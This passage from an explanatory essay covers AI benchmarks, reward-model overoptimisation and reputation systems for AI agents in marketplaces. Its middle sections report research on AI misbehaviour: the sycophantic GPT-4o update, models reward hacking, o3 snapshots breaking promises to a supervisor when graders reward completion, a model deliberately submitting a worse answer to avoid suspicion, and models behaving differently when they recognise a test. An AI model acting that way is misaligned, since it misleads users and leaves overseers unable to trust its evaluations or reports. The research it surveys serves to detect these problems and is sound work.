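Keeping a benchmark's questions private makes leakage and deliberate preparation harder. It also stops outsiders from finding errors in the questions or checking the grading, so buyers have to trust whoever runs the test.

A leaderboard's curator can be hard to trust when it has other business with the companies it ranks. Bansal and Maini's main example is Scale AI, which ran a private leaderboard and evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere, both of which it listed as customers. A company that sells training data and also grades the models trained on it has a reason to choose questions that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini saw no sign of this in Scale AI's rankings, but they recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and keep evaluation separate from data sales.

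Bias can arise even if the curator is scrupulous. To illustrate this, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert staff of two curators. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 51 per cent of the time, and Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 61 per cent of the time. In ratings, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o was the judge and 81 points behind when Claude was.

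The experiment can't show which judge was more accurate, since the copy trained on Claude's answers may really have been better. Language models also tend to favour their own writing, perhaps more than human experts do. But the disagreement is several times larger than chance would produce from testing ten variants with 3,000 votes each, and neither judge had seen the other's questions or leaked its own.

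Private test questions are also hard to keep secret. When a curator tests a model through its developer's own service, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could keep them. The curator therefore needs to replace the questions regularly. Publishing the retired questions would let outsiders check past grading with little harm to future tests. Private tests are most useful when the curator earns nothing from the companies it ranks and limits how often each may try. Without such a limit, a developer that can submit 27 variants and choose one result to publish benefits from luck on a secret test just as it does on a public one.

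## Training AI systems directly on the score

A developer that publishes the best of 27 variants is choosing among finished models, but developers can also use a score to change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of software tests or another model. After many rounds, the model tends to repeat the behaviors that scored well, and its developer may not know exactly which behaviors those are.

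### Selection without intent

The operators in the signalling models weigh the cost of a higher score against what it brings in. Training can raise a score without anyone making that calculation. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and that users give flattering answers 1.2 points on average and other answers 1 point. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their points, the share of flattering answers rises to 44 per cent after one round and to about 80 per cent after ten, even though nobody asked for flattery or intended to deceive anyone.

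George Price published the general rule in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is how much of the trait an answer has, *w* is the answer's reward, Cov is the covariance and bars mark averages. In the example, the covariance is 0.048 and the average reward is 1.08, which gives the first rise of 4.4 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to language models and uses the name "hitchhikers" for traits that spread although the reward does not target them. A trait only has to occur more often in answers that score well. If careful answers tend to be long, for example, rewarding care will also make answers longer.

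Selection can continue after a model's release. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies whose human users reward some actions and discard copies that take other actions. Clients who rehire some agents and drop the rest would have a similar effect, even if no developer trained on their ratings.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested whether models learn to exploit flaws that nobody points out to them. In four training games, each with a different loophole, they often did. Models, like operators, differ in gaming ability. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for ways to do so. GPT-OSS models carried a habit of cheating over to new problems much more readily.

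### When the true reward turns down

People compare a limited number of answers in pairs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then scores the AI system's answers during training, because asking people to judge every answer would be slow and expensive. Training adjusts the system to raise these scores, which are only a proxy for what people want.

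Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training on a score goes on for too long. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which stood for true reward.

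They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the alternative was reinforcement learning. With both, true reward first rose and then fell. The fitted curves are

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

*R* is the average true reward, counted from zero for the original model. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's choice of answers has moved from the original's. The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger *α* means faster gains at the start, and a larger *β* means that over-optimisation eats into them sooner. The logarithm is the natural one. (The second formula can't be right for very small distances, where its slope is infinite.)

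For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the first curve can be used to choose how many answers to draw. The table uses invented constants, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Answers drawn | Distance *d* | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

True reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Going somewhat past the peak does little harm here, since drawing 1,000 answers instead of 147 lowers true reward by only 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000 well.

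Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it would raise true reward by less than the proxy score, but would never lower it. Picking the highest-scoring of several Arena variants has the same effect. The proxies must therefore have erred in another way, perhaps by scoring the unusual answers that optimisation reached too highly.

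Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher true reward and less over-optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

### How much training the ratings can support

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used to measure true reward. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

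The 2022 study had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in average true reward is at most

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of true reward across possible answers, *K* is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. A developer who lets the model move further than the data support gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

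The limit rises slowly. When *K* is large, raising *pM* from a thousand to a million increases the greatest possible gain from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues tested the general shape of this law with up to 300,000 comparisons on requests from Arena's users, and it accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

All three studies used AI models to define true reward, so they measure how a proxy fails to match the judgments it learns from. They don't test whether those judgments are good. If customers prefer flattery, collecting more of their ratings only makes the proxy better at predicting that preference.

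### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

ChatGPT's users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a ChatGPT update that increased flattery also added these marks to the signals used in training. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' marks probably made the flattery worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

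OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If users reward agreeable answers during training, they will reward them in the trial too, so the trial could not expose the problem. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

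This is a very direct case of ratings pulling behaviour away from quality, since users in the trial liked a model that OpenAI soon judged unfit for use. It is less clear how much the thumbs data contributed, because the update also included other changes. OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, does not include a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without that data.

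OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Registries could likewise give more weight to later ratings of agents. A client who rates a security audit on delivery is mostly rating how thorough the report looks, but a year later may know what the agent missed.

### Models that side with their grader

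Flattery exploits one preference of one group of raters, but a model could also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

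The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of other parties. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the automatic grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy tends to write in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

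The model has to learn both that the grader likes a style and that users don't. If it learned only the grader's preference, it might infer that users share it and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the request, because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

The researchers first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this error mainly to how they had trained that model.

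Across four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, the grader's influence grew as training went on, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. These results are averages over 14 sets of coding tasks, and the growth was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

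| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke the promise almost as often before it received any documents as it did after the first set, so the first set changed little and the large effect came from the second. The late model became honest very readily once its training material indicated that honesty would be graded. A buyer therefore couldn't infer from its score on an honesty test how it behaves when nobody is grading. In a similar task that gave the model a reason to falsify reports, the gap between the two versions was again small early in training and large later.

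Training a model to cheat has a stronger effect. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, and the grader's influence on that version's coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the influence rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Some models trained this way may not end up siding with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, so the evidence is limited.

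### What varied training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and each time a strategy earns reward, the odds of using it rise by 1 per cent. With ten equally common environments, a trick that works in only one of them earns reward in 100 steps, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. With 100 environments, it earns reward in ten steps, and its odds rise by only about 10 per cent. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader checks, could earn reward in all 1,000 steps in both cases, which would multiply its odds by about 21,000.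 In the toy model, reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy even if it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough.

But doing the task properly also works in many environments, so variety should favor both competence and reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Which of the two gains more presumably depends on how often graders reward something other than good work. Adding more environments would make scores less honest if their graders were careless, but not necessarily if the grading were good.

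### When a model recognises the test

A test score is useful to buyers only if the agent behaves on their jobs as it did on the test. Suppose agent A cuts corners on 2 per cent of the tasks it recognises as tests and on 30 per cent of all others. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test tasks, the test finds it cutting corners 7.6 per cent of the time. Agent B cuts corners 10 per cent of the time everywhere. The test ranks A first, although A cuts corners three times as often as B on real jobs. Adding more tasks would make the measured rates more precise but would not correct the ranking. If A came to recognise 95 per cent of the test tasks, its measured rate would fall to 3.4 per cent with no change in its ordinary work.

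In 2026, developers and evaluators reported signs that some models were aware of being graded or trained. An Anthropic report, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found signs of grader awareness in one model's internal activity in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the request nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Reading a model's written reasoning can therefore miss this awareness. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that, unprompted, considered how its actions during an evaluation might influence its later training.

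A model could recognise a test and still behave as usual, so awareness alone does not distort a score. But there is some evidence that awareness can matter. When Anthropic suppressed another model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Recognition can also lower a score. In another Anthropic case, a model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect one would look suspicious.

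Client ratings have the advantage of coming from real jobs. But ERC-8004 registries publish which wallets leave ratings, so an agent could check whether a client tends to rate before deciding how much computing time to spend on the job. Training on the ratings could reinforce this behavior without anyone programming it, for the same reason that it can reinforce flattery.

### Telling real gains from gamed ones

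Developers still train on scores because it often works. In the 2022 curves, optimising the proxy also raised true reward, up to a peak.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Their first reward was higher when the findings were more alarming, and their second was a pass or fail on models with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge choose the better of two investigations of the same model, and made sure that half of the training cases had nothing to find. On tests kept out of training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more capable Opus 4.6, and false alarms remained rare. Its investigations also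 became more realistic, although the reward did not separately target realism. The improvement carried over to a different set of models and different software.

Desirable traits can generalize in the same way. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, and the model improved in subject areas the training did not cover. Other models improved much less.

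In both projects, the evidence for real improvement is a higher score on something the training did not include. If an agent gains 20 points on a familiar test and 15 on a fresh test of the same skill, most of the gain is probably real. A fresh test of a different skill provides weaker evidence. For example, the Cohere model that improved on Arena-style requests but not on MMLU may have become better at conversation, which MMLU does not measure.

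Testing a system on new questions is not enough if the grader has the same weakness as the score used in training. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update used new conversations but still relied on what users liked at the time. A better check would have used people who could judge whether the advice was sound and had no reason to enjoy the flattery.

Developers can also score successive snapshots of a model with both the training grader and an independent one. If the independent score keeps rising, training is still useful, even if the training score rises faster. If the independent score starts to fall while the training score climbs, training has passed the point where it improves the model. Marketplaces rarely see snapshots, but they can have experts judge a sample of real jobs from each released version of an agent.

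An evaluator can test whether an agent behaves well only when it expects grading by running the same tasks with and without visible signs of a test. A difference in behaviour is informative, but finding none may only mean that the agent recognised both versions as tests. Højmark and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training the model on invented documents about the grader, so that this information did not appear in the test itself. Because the method requires further training, outsiders can apply it to models with downloadable weights but generally need the developer's help with other models.

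## Identity changes and the temptation to cash in a good reputation

A rating or test result describes past work, so it helps a buyer only if its name still refers to the same agent and operator. Operators can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. They can also keep a good name in use while changing the agent or operator behind it.

### What newcomers pay when names are free

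Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied whitewashing with a repeated game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each period, many players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, newcomers permanently replace a share *α* of the players. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name, but a player can take a new name for free.

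If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation by cheating only against those who had just cheated. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can take a new name and be trusted as much as any newcomer. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. That threat deters deliberate cheating, but in a large population someone soon makes a mistake or cheats for fun, and cooperation then ends for everybody.

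A sturdier convention makes newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats with probability *q*. All other pairs cooperate. An established player then averages 1 + *αq* a period and a newcomer 1 − 2(1 − *α*)*q*, a difference of (2 − *α*)*q*. Cheating out of turn brings a player 1 more today. It costs that difference in the next period, if the player is still in the game, which has probability 1 − *α*. So cheating does not pay if

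(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*q* ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each period, *q* must be at least 0.585. At that minimum, newcomers lose about 0.05 in their first period, while established players get about 1.06. The average player gets 0.95 instead of 1, because dues take 2 from a newcomer and give the established player only 1.

Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or starting over under a new identity would be attractive, and taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap. Honest newcomers are treated the same way because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The premium that eBay buyers paid the postcard dealer's established identity is consistent with this result.

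An entry fee could replace distrust of newcomers, but a suitable fee may not exist. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten periods on average, and a fee hurts wealthy players only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Stopping wealthy players from cheating would take a fee of about 111, but the game is worth at most 10 to a poor player.

They preferred to limit each person to one name per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity, then uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign a name it cannot see. Players trust only signed names, so they can trust newcomers without learning their identities. In a market for agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because one operator can create any number of agents.

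### Reputation as capital

In this game, an agent gains the same amount from cheating however good its record is. But an agent with a better record attracts more business, so its operator has more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli build their model in *Tempting the Agent* around this difference.

Reputation in the model has two parts, the agent's score *F* and the depth *M* of the record behind it, both between 0 and 1. They determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. Volume rises with both parts and is zero if either is zero. In the numerical examples it is the square root of the product *FM*, so an agent with a perfect score but a depth of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the full volume.

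In each period the operator chooses between honest work and theft. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each unit of volume, and good service raises the score. A thief takes a share *θ* of the volume, for example by disappearing with clients' funds, then pays *r* to restart with almost no reputation. A better reputation therefore raises both the future fees a thief gives up and the amount it can take today.

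A marketplace can make theft less attractive by requiring a deposit. Suppose the operator deposits a share *d* of the volume and loses it after a theft, and that tying up each unit of deposit costs *a* per period. If only the current period counts, and good service costs nothing extra, theft pays when

(*θ* − *d*)*v* − *r* > (*f* − *ad*)*v*.

Solving for *d* gives the deposit below which theft is attractive:

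(*θ* − *f* − *r*/*v*) / (1 − *a*).

Let the stealable share be 0.6, the fee 0.05, the restart cost 0.05 and the cost of tying up the deposit 0.02. At the full volume of 1, the threshold is 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51.

| Volume | Honest income, no deposit | Gain from theft, no deposit | Deposit needed, as a share of volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
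| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.02 | none |

Busier agents need a larger deposit even as a share of their volume, because the fixed restart cost is smaller relative to that volume. The deposit is also expensive for honest operators, since tying up 0.51 consumes a fifth of the fee. If honest service costs the operator 0.02 a period, which a thief saves, the deposit threshold at full volume rises to 0.53.

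### When future income counts

Most operators would also consider future periods. Let *β* be the value an operator places today on receiving 1 in the next period. Suppose reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent keeps its present volume, while a restarted agent gets almost no business. Without a deposit, honesty is then worth *fv*/(1 − *β*) and theft is worth *θv* − *r*.

When *β* is 0.9, honesty is worth 0.5*v* and theft is worth 0.6*v* − 0.05, so the two are equal at half the full volume. An operator with less business stays honest and one with more steals, so in this case an agent becomes dangerous once its reputation is good enough. When *β* is 0.95, honesty is worth *v*, which is more than theft is worth at any volume. In general, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*), and less tempting if *θ* is smaller.

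Future income also reduces the deposit a marketplace needs. When *β* is 0.9, a deposit of about 0.06 of the volume is enough to deter theft at full volume, compared with 0.51 when only the current period counts.

These figures assume that a restart is ruinous. Suppose instead that a thief with *β* at 0.95 gets no business for some periods and then recovers the full volume. Theft at full volume is then profitable if the gap lasts 14 periods or fewer. Newcomers' dues therefore deter theft here as well, because distrust of new names slows recovery. On the open registries, where false ratings are cheap, the score recovers quickly, but depth takes longer unless the operator buys that too.

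Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, with a stealable share of 0.7, a fee of 0.06 and a restart cost of 0.05. They counted the combinations of score and depth that make theft the operator's best choice. Larger deposits and more weight on future income generally reduced that number. When reputation changed very slowly and *β* was 0.9, theft was best only for agents with strong reputations, and a large enough deposit made honesty best for them too. When each period's results made up 10 or 20 per cent of the reputation, the slow-change formula became inaccurate and temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation.

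They also compared two consequences of theft. In one, the thief must start again under a new name. In the other, it keeps its name and record and receives only a bad rating. Having to start again generally reduced the number of cases in which theft was the best choice, because the thief lost more. So taking a new name to escape a bad record, or whitewashing, is not always the thief's best option. An agent with 500 ratings averaging 95 still averages 94.8 after a rating of zero, so its operator would have no reason to give up the name. A registry has to make a proven theft count for much more than one bad rating before the cost of a new name matters.

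In the model, a larger deposit can increase the temptation for the busiest agents if tying up money costs more per period than 1 − *β*. Under the model's assumptions, and when reputation changes very slowly, a larger deposit never leads an honest operator to steal. Larger deposits also lead honest operators to put less effort into quality, because they earn less from the extra business that a better score would bring.

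The model's main weakness is that clients never learn. They keep entrusting the full volume to agents with good reputations even when theft is the operator's best choice. In an equilibrium, clients would expect the theft and would probably respond by splitting large jobs or paying in stages. Either would lower the share an operator can steal at once, and might be cheaper than a deposit. The parameter values are illustrative, so the results show how the incentives work but don't measure how common theft is.

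### Whether language-model agents can have a reputation

Gatta and colleagues treat the agent and its operator as one party. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, look at the agent alone and argue that it is not the kind of thing that can have a reputation. They draw on research on evolution, game theory and online markets to derive eight preconditions for reputation to work, and argue that language-model agents undermine all of them.

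| Precondition | Why agents fail it, according to Hu and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| The rated party persists | Any component can change while the name stays the same |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Prompts, updates and long conversations alter behaviour |
| The same parties meet repeatedly | A different configuration may do the next job |
| Both sides remember | A model's weights do not change after a job, and operators can wipe its stored memory |
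| Others can observe behaviour | An agent may behave well only under evaluation |
| Penalties hurt | An agent does not suffer and carries no lesson forward |
| A new identity is costly | A fresh copy can start within seconds |
| Others learn from penalties | Agents do not learn from one another's punishment |

They trace these failures to four features of the agents. An agent combines a model, instructions, tools and memory, so it has no fixed boundary. Its character is a role that can shift even without a new prompt. In research they cite, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. Its memory can be detached and tampered with, and one attack succeeded in planting false memories 98.2 per cent of the time. Finally, agents are so easy to copy and replace that no single copy is worth protecting.

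The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never settled who is responsible when one of these states commits an offence or signs a contract. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because they don't share a body. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents, and recommend instead monitoring agents as they work and automatically restricting those that depart from their declared behaviour.

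They also point out that automation makes an old fraud faster. An agent can do thousands of small jobs in a few hours and then exploit the resulting record in one large job. This is the theft in Gatta and colleagues' model, but with a much shorter wait between thefts.

### Holding the operator responsible

Most of the table describes the agent, and much of it doesn't hold if the score belongs to the operator. A company that operates agents persists from one job to the next. It remembers complaints, loses money when clients leave, and can see what happened to a competitor that cheated. It can also replace a model that keeps failing. The agent doesn't need to feel anything, because in Gatta and colleagues' model the threat of lost fees is enough, as long as whoever decides what the agent does cares about money.

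Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow longer and blame falls on people who had little control over the outcome. It would fail completely for agents that have no principal. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes such agents, which would act without a human sponsor and put up their reputation as collateral. Hu and colleagues cite agents that already control their own wallets, but give no figures on how common they are.

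Their answer to the example of corporations, which have reputations but no bodies, also weakens their case. They say corporate reputation works because shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. An agent with an operator has such people too. The objection is therefore strong against agents without principals and against anonymous registries, but much weaker where a marketplace knows whom it can penalise.

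*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes linking each agent's identity to a user or institution whose identity someone has checked, in a form that protects privacy. An operator who abandoned a bad agent would then be linked to the same verified identity when it registered the next one. The link is only as reliable as the verification, since an operator might use someone else's identity documents or set up a new company.

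### New names, sold names and replaced models

Knowing the operator solves only part of the problem, because a score can lose its connection to an agent's future work in three ways.

| What happens | Name | Operator | Model | Why the score misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator takes a new name | New | Same | Same or new | A bad record disappears |
| The operator sells the identity | Same | New | Same or new | The new operator did not earn the record |
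| The operator replaces the model | Same | Same | New | The record describes another model's work |

A score attached to a verified operator carries over when the operator takes a new name, and it exposes a sale if the marketplace checks the operator again after each transfer. But it does little about a replaced model, because the operator is the same. A score attached to a fixed version of the agent stops applying when the model changes, but it doesn't show who now controls the agent or what that operator did under earlier names. A buyer worried about theft and poor work needs to know the records of both the operator and the version.

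Copying a trusted agent is a limited threat because the copy does not receive the original's ratings. Hu and colleagues warn that someone could imitate such an agent and run the copy under another name, but the copy gains only if buyers trust it because it resembles the original. If a buyer could verify that the copy was identical in every part, the original's record would be good evidence about the quality of the copy's work, though not about the honesty of whoever runs it.

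### Sold identities

The owner of an agent's token on an open registry can transfer it like any other token, and the agent's ratings go with it. Xiong and colleagues note that a transfer clears the agent's payment address, so money does not go to the previous owner by mistake, but the ratings remain.

Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who found that a market in names gives an operator about to retire a reason to behave well until the end, because it can sell its name. But he also found that names can pass from more skilled to less skilled operators, which makes names less informative.

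Judging by the earlier figures, whether a thief would outbid an honest buyer for an identity depends on *β*. With *β* at 0.9, an identity with full volume is worth 0.5 to an honest operator and 0.6 to a thief who plans to steal once and never return, and so has no restart cost. With *β* at 0.95, the honest operator would pay up to 1 and outbid the thief. So the conditions that tempt an owner to steal also let thieves outbid honest buyers, and an owner who is unwilling to steal may still sell the identity to a thief.

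Transfers are common, but there is little evidence that agents are sold for their reputations. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. About 83 per cent took place within roughly a day and a half of the first registration, when few agents can have had a reputation worth buying. In many transfers, a platform is probably handing over an identity it registered for someone else. Xiong and colleagues found that one platform on Base registered 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

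A scoring service could count only the ratings an agent received after its last transfer, since the registry shows when that was. This would fail when control changes without a visible transfer. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, an agent's identity can belong to another token, and whoever buys that token gains control of the agent without changing the agent's own ownership record. Another Ethereum standard uses names from the Ethereum Name Service as identities, and the new owner of a name inherits the trust others had placed in it. An operator can also sell the wallet's secret key, or the company that holds it, and leave no trace on the registry.

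Bad records need different treatment from good ones. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's identities on several blockchains, counts good ratings only while a link is active but keeps penalties after the agent removes it. An operator therefore cannot escape a penalty by disconnecting the identity that received it. The operator could presumably still open a new account with no links, so the rule helps only if buyers distrust such accounts. That distrust again hurts honest newcomers.

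### The same name with a different model

An agent's model can change for honest reasons. Developers regularly update hosted models, and an operator may switch because the new model is better. But an operator can also earn a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. The draft of *ERC-8004* lets an agent's owner update the agent's description file at any time and does not require the file to name the model.

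Suppose an agent has completed 95 per cent of 400 jobs, and its operator switches to a model that completes 70 per cent. The plain average does not fall to 90 per cent until the new model has done about 100 jobs and failed about 30 of them, compared with about five for the old model. If the scoring service had cut the weight of the old record to a tenth when the model changed, the average would have fallen to 90 per cent after about ten jobs.

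*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which earlier evidence expires when an agent's model changes and the agent has to pass new checks. To detect such changes, *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* would add a digest of the agent's model weights, prompt template and tool permissions to its identity. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Each new version would get its own entry, and the blockchain would record how one version led to the next. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) likewise recommends tying an identity to the operator, the software version and evidence of past behaviour, among other things.

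Hu and colleagues recommend binding an agent's identity to its configuration and resetting its reputation after any change. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that reputation is inapplicable, because resetting a score would be pointless if it had never meant anything. Although they are right that a score attached only to a name can suddenly become worthless, a score attached to a fixed version can still predict how that version will work.

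Keeping a model's weights the same from job to job prevents it from learning from a bad rating, but makes its behaviour easier to predict, because it cannot become lazy or dishonest between jobs as a person might. Its behaviour still depends on what it reads. An attacker may take control of it by hiding instructions in a document, and a record from ordinary jobs provides little evidence of how well it resists such attacks. Long conversations and stored memories can also change its behaviour, so a version's record best predicts its behaviour on jobs that start from the same fixed state.

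Deciding which changes to an agent should reset its score is difficult. If even correcting a typo in a prompt resets it, an operator that makes weekly improvements never builds up a record, while one that leaves known faults alone keeps its record. If small changes do not reset the score, an operator can make a large change in small steps. A scoring service could rerun a fixed set of private tasks after each change and keep more of the old record when the results are similar. Each rerun costs money, and the tasks may not detect what has changed.

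Computing a digest also requires access to the model's files. Many operators rent a model from its developer and never see the weights, so they cannot compute one or be sure that the developer has not updated the model. For those agents, a buyer's best evidence is the developer's statement of which version is running, together with regular tests that would reveal a sudden change in behaviour.

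## Deposits, audits and penalties for false scores

The tests that would reveal a replaced model are a form of audit. A marketplace can also audit a score, for example by having experts redo a sample of the jobs behind it, and can penalise operators whose scores are false. As with the sparrows' bibs, the penalty can keep scores honest with little harm to honest operators, provided it falls mainly on cheats.

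### How accurate checks separate good agents from bad

Suppose a false high score gains an operator *G*, an audit takes place with probability *p* and always exposes a false score, and an exposed operator pays a penalty *F*. Cheating then costs *pF* on average, so deterrence requires

*F* ≥ *G*/*p*.

If *G* is 60, as in the earlier examples, and *p* is 0.05, the penalty must be at least 1,200. (This assumes that the operator keeps the 60. If the marketplace takes that back too, 1,140 is enough.)

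The penalty is the same for everyone, as was the listing fee that failed to separate good agents from bad. The penalty works because bad agents are much more likely to incur it. If audits wrongly condemn 1 per cent of the good agents they examine, a good agent's operator expects to lose 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,200, or 0.6, while a bad agent's operator expects to lose 60. The audit's accuracy creates the difference in cost that Spence assumed in his model.

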